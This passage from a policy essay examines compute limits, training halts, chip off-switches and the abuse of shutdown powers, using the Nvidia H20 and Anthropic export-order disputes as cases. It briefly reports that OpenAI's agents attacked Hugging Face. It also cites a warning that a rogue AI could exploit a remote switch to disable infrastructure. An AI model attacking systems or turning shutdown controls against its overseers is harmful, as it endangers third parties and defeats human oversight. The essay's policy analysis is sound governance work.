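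Recent evidence supports the claim that developers with the most computing power reach new capabilities first. The best models still come from companies with enormous numbers of chips. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind the leaders even as it matches what they could do before.

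The head start is shorter than the formula suggests. The largest released Chinese models used about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's compute, which should put them 2.9 years behind at a rate of 3 times a year, and just over a year behind even at 20 times a year. The measured gap between open and closed models is four to eight months. The gap may be smaller than predicted because Grok 4 is unusually inefficient, because distillation helped, or because public tests overstate the abilities of models that are behind. The leading companies are even closer to each other. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months' progress, on a scale where the frontier advances 0.55 units a year.

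Controlling large amounts of compute seems to delay well-funded rivals by months and small groups by perhaps a few years. As with the gap between open and closed models, a delay of months helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. Pilz and colleagues add that even a much better model might not find a cure for a pathogen that a weaker model had helped to design.

They also note that leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. A legal halt on training creates such a ceiling, because developers who obey it stop advancing while better methods continue to bring others up to their level. Leaders who had been using their advantage for defence would slowly lose it, unless the halt also slowed the improvement of methods.

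### Would a halt store up a larger jump?

According to the overhang argument, a halt could make AI development more dangerous when it ends. Chips and methods would keep accumulating while nobody used them for large training runs. Once the halt ended or someone broke it, developers could make years of progress in months, and society would have had no experience with the systems in between. Sam Altman made a related point in 2023, writing that developing advanced AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

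Suppose that during a three-year halt, the world's stock of chips doubled each year and training methods became three times as efficient each year. The largest possible training run, measured by the computation it would need with today's methods, would grow sixfold a year and be 216 times larger by the end. Without the halt, developers would have reached that size in steps and could have noticed problems along the way.

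But a halt would probably slow both kinds of growth. Companies buy many of their chips to train better models, and would buy fewer if they couldn't train them. They would also learn less about new methods without large training runs to test them on. If a research ban stopped methods from improving while the chip stock doubled every year, total growth over three years would be 8-fold instead of 216-fold. If governments also paused chip production, there would be little overhang from either source.

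Governments could also raise the limit gradually. Tripling it every six months would spread a 216-fold rise over at least two years, with time to test the models at each stage. This works only if they can still enforce the limit, because a country that broke the halt would not follow the schedule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if existing chips survive, a government could leave the agreement and quickly build a dangerous system. If everyone dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of the models they use now.

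Delaying a halt creates a similar problem, because companies are adding chips faster now than they would under one. A later halt would begin with more chips and better methods. Altman's argument is also in tension with OpenAI's role in building some of the world's largest data centres. The overhang is a good reason not to halt only training while chips and methods keep improving for years, but it is a much weaker reason to reject a halt altogether.

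### How often would the limits need revising?

Sastry and colleagues recommended reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year. At the rates above, the abilities attainable under a fixed limit would grow between yearly reviews by as much as if developers had 3 to 20 times more compute. The table shows how fast a ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to keep the same abilities out of reach, and what would happen if nobody changed it.

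| Yearly efficiency gain | Limit has to halve every | Limit after two years | Time until a run at an unchanged limit matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.5 years |
| 20 times | 2.8 months | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.1 years |

The limits would therefore need review at least every six months, and every three months would be safer until researchers have better estimates. If the research ban worked, the limits could stay in place for longer.

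Lower limits also mean monitoring smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues say that if research continued, the smallest cluster inspectors have to watch would shrink threefold a year. Their starting point of 16 H100s would drop to about five after a year and to less than one during the third. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers, which is why the draft includes a research ban.

Each reduction would also make somebody's lawful work illegal, so officials would face pressure to postpone it, and under the MIRI draft a single veto could block it. It would be better for the agreement to lower the limit on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed that methods were improving more slowly. The draft's 30-day emergency power would still be needed for a sudden advance like the transformer, because a scheduled reduction would come too late.

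## Who would hold the power to switch AI off, and how could it be abused?

If governments keep lowering limits on compute as AI methods improve, the officials who enforce the limits will gain authority over more computers. They could also turn a power meant for emergencies to other purposes. Governments now mostly have to work through companies, by ordering a developer to withdraw a model or a cloud provider to close an account. An off-switch built into chips could let officials stop a machine in another country without the cooperation of anyone there.

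### Cutting off critics and allies

An official could punish a critic without admitting it by relying on a vague legal standard and secret evidence, as long as the company obeyed. The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how hard it is for outsiders to rule out such a motive.

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label followed a dispute in which the company insisted on safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that some people therefore suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. No public evidence shows that it did. Officials lifted the order after 18 days and never touched the company's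 other models, which counts somewhat against the suspicion, though a retaliatory order could have looked much the same.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, and Anthropic said that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. The Commerce Department didn't publish the letter, and Harvard Law Review notes that the public could read it only after Bloomberg published a copy four days later. Commerce regularly sends such private letters to chip exporters, but Just Security says those usually concern particular buyers, while this one covered every foreign national in the world. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the department had still not explained the controls when it lifted them.

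### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

A year earlier, China had accused the American company Nvidia of giving its chips a hidden off-switch. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors", or hidden ways into a device. According to Tang's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts, as well as American lawmakers who wanted location tracking on exported chips.

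According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, these experts said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. That claim concerns what Nvidia could build and doesn't establish that the H20 had a shutdown feature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. Outsiders could not easily confirm this because Nvidia keeps its full chip designs secret.

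In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that a phone's remote-wipe feature is acceptable because it is optional and the owner controls it, while a hard-wired kill switch is a flaw that the owner can't remove. The tracking software that Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud companies to use in November 2026 falls between the two. It can't disable a chip, but it is no longer optional for those companies.

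By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using H20s. The guidance was strongest for work related to government or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing also wanted to promote domestic chips, so fear of a backdoor may not have been its main reason. Still, the regulator could cite the Chip Security Act, even though the bill had only been proposed and had made no progress in Congress since May.

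### Why other countries want their own controls

The United States can cut off a country that depends on American technology, for example by refusing to sell it chips or by ordering a company to cut off its users. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the Chinese government's worry about American control over China's supply of advanced chips. This risk would exist even if no chip had a backdoor.

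The order to Anthropic showed US allies the same risk. President Macron warned of the damage such cut-offs could cause, and companies began advertising models that no foreign government could withdraw. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order also worried developers and their customers. China has proposed an export licensing system that would give Beijing similar power over Chinese companies' models.

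Countries that build their own chips and models are safer from an arbitrary cut-off but harder to include in a justified halt. A government that uses its control for minor disputes may therefore have less control when something dangerous happens.

### Watching private computing

An authority needs some information about a computation to decide when to stop it. It would learn little from the total FLOP used, but an inspector who repeats part of a training run, as some proposals suggest, could see the data, which might include medical records or a company's private code. Even basic figures can be sensitive. Sastry and colleagues point out that a rival could use them to estimate the cost of reproducing a model, and that only a few employees inside the leading companies know some of the details regulators want.

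Companies also monitor people for safety reasons. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this caused real problems with customers. The requirement seems a reasonable response to the danger, but a government might demand the stored conversations, or a thief might steal them.

Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the flexHEG device, accept that governments could use it to make mass surveillance and control more efficient. They reply that a determined government could do much the same without it, by letting only licensed cloud companies buy AI chips and requiring those companies to monitor their customers. This is true, but the expense and visibility of surveillance give people some protection, which the device could reduce. Their design does prevent the device from sending out information unless the owner has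 reviewed and permitted it.

### Protecting the companies already ahead

Safety rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose inspecting a training run costs $1 million, whatever its size. That adds 0.2% to the cost of the $440 million example run, but 23% to the cost of a $4.4 million run. Large companies can also afford more lobbyists, and may persuade regulators to write rules that suit them.

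A halt could protect leading AI companies from competition even more. Under the MIRI agreement, people could keep using existing models trained with more compute than the new limit allows. OpenAI could keep selling its best models for years while the law stopped anyone from training a competitor. The agreement would also restrict research into better methods, which would otherwise help competitors catch up. A long halt would probably need rules on what the owners of these models may charge and whom they may refuse to serve.

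### What a thief could do with the key

The danger from a stolen signing key depends on what the chips do without instructions. If they run until they receive a signed order to stop, a thief can stop every chip that accepts the key, because the thief's orders carry a valid signature. Sastry and colleagues add that an AI system acting against its developers' wishes could exploit a remote switch to disable computing infrastructure.

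If the chips instead stop unless they receive regular licences, a thief can use the key to keep forbidden chips running. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to prevent the real licences from being issued or delivered, for example by disabling the licensing office.

NVIDIA points out that its processors are used in CT scanners and in systems for air-traffic radar tracking and city traffic. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if such systems have no proper backup. This is a strong argument against putting a switch in every processor, but a weaker one against controls on data-centre AI chips, because those controls would normally exclude the chip inside a scanner. However, a hospital or power company that runs important software in a cloud data centre could lose it in an attack aimed at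 an AI developer using the same site.

Both organisations cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the early 1990s to encrypt calls while letting the government listen in. Only one commercial phone ever used it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while stopping the government from decrypting their calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access, but the case is better evidence that owners can evade a built-in control than that strangers can take it over.

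### Technical safeguards

Restricting the rules to very large clusters would exempt nearly all personal and small-business computing, but it wouldn't protect a hospital that depends on a large data centre. The protection would also shrink as more ordinary companies used large clusters and as a halt had to cover smaller clusters.

Several people or countries could share the key, so that none of them could use it alone. Some nuclear weapons already have locks that need more than one authorised person to open. Suppose seven countries each hold a key, and any five can order a shutdown. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get five or more is about 1 in 170,000. With a single key it would be 1 in 20. The real risk would be higher, because the same software flaw might expose several keys at once.

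Shared keys also make it harder to act in a real emergency. If each country has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least three of the seven refuse and block the shutdown is about 15%. If all seven had to agree, the chance of a block would be 79%.

If the same five-of-seven rule governs expiring licences, five countries have to agree to keep the chips running, so any three can stop them all by refusing to sign. FlexHEG may have a similar problem, since it may need regular updates to keep working. As a partial remedy, Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could have a permanent right to return to basic rules that limit only cluster size. This would prevent a few governments from shutting down everyone's chips or forcing ever stricter rules on them. But it would also weaken the power to halt chips, since an owner could escape any newer rule by returning to the basic ones.

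Open designs would let a buyer's own experts look for a hidden switch. Petrie and colleagues want owners to be able to build the device's firmware themselves from published code. But publishing a design doesn't prove the factory followed it, so buyers would also need to inspect production or test randomly chosen chips.

### Legal safeguards

Court review is useful only if it is quick. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). But it sued 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A law could require a hearing within, say, three days. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, with security-cleared lawyers arguing the company's side.

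An expiry date would make officials justify an order again before extending it. A seven-day limit on the June order would have required them to renew it before Anthropic's fix was ready, while a 14-day limit would have ended the order only four days earlier than it did. An expiry date would offer less protection against a switch already built into a chip.

The letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. But applying for a licence is different from appealing against the finding that a model is dangerous. To appeal, a company has to know what the finding is. Just Security suggests that Commerce publish guidance on the nature of the threat, what would remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. Some of this information might help attackers, but the government could share those details privately with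 the company and the court.

Exempting hospitals, power systems and other critical services would reduce the harm from a mistaken order. It would protect less against someone using a stolen key, since a chip can't detect whether it is serving a hospital. Someone would have to register exempt chips in advance and give them a different key. Those chips would then be the obvious place to hide a forbidden model, so they would need more inspections than others.

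The table gives a judgement of whether each safeguard would have changed the outcome of the two disputes.

| Safeguard | H20 chips, 2025 | Order to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only very large clusters | No, since Beijing was most worried about government use, whatever the scale | No, since the order restricted a hosted model |
| Shared keys | Only if the H20 had a switch to share | Possibly, if a second body had to approve the order |
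| Open, auditable design | Possibly, if fear of a backdoor was the main reason | No |
| Court review | No, since Beijing wouldn't rely on an American court | Yes, if the court had ruled within days |
| Expiry date | No | Slightly, by forcing officials to justify a renewal |
| Appeal with written reasons | No | Probably, by leading to a narrower order or an earlier fix |
| Exemptions for critical services | No, since Washington could withdraw them | Partly, by letting security teams keep access |

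The safeguards that would have helped Anthropic depend on American courts and officials following the law. China would need safeguards that its own engineers could check. An off-switch that several countries had to trust would therefore need both legal and technical protection.

### The danger of leaving it to companies

Without a public power to intervene, a few companies would make many of these decisions. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that control over computation was fairly widely distributed, but by the end of 2025 five companies held most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used its own threshold to decide that gpt-oss was safe to publish, and nobody can reverse that decision. It also decided for itself when to resume training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Lieu argues that the attack would have been a felony if a human had carried it out.

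DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would let CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, order leading developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the problem won't be that simple to fix. The Hugging Face attack supports this doubt, because a switch would have been of little use until OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

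Some people who want governments to have this power also want limits on it. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that countries should build the ability to stop, and that having an off-switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development, according to openparliament.ca. Amodei wrote in June that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, based on outside assessments. Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes.

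Who can be trusted with a shutdown may depend on the task. A company knows best how to shut down its own systems safely, but has a financial reason to judge them harmless. An outside evaluator can judge the danger more fairly, but has no mandate to weigh it against the public's other interests. A government has that mandate, but may use a shutdown against its critics. It would be safer to have an evaluator assess the danger, a government decide, the company carry out the order and a court review it. In June, the Commerce Department apparently relied on its own testing centre for the finding, and its secretary then signed the order.

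Dividing the work takes time, which matters most when a company is about to do something irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. If a temporary order against a hosted model expires too soon, the government can issue another, but if an order against publishing weights expires before a court has heard the case, the company can publish them before the court rules. An order against publication should therefore stay in force until the court rules, and the court should have a short deadline so that officials can't use the delay as a ban.
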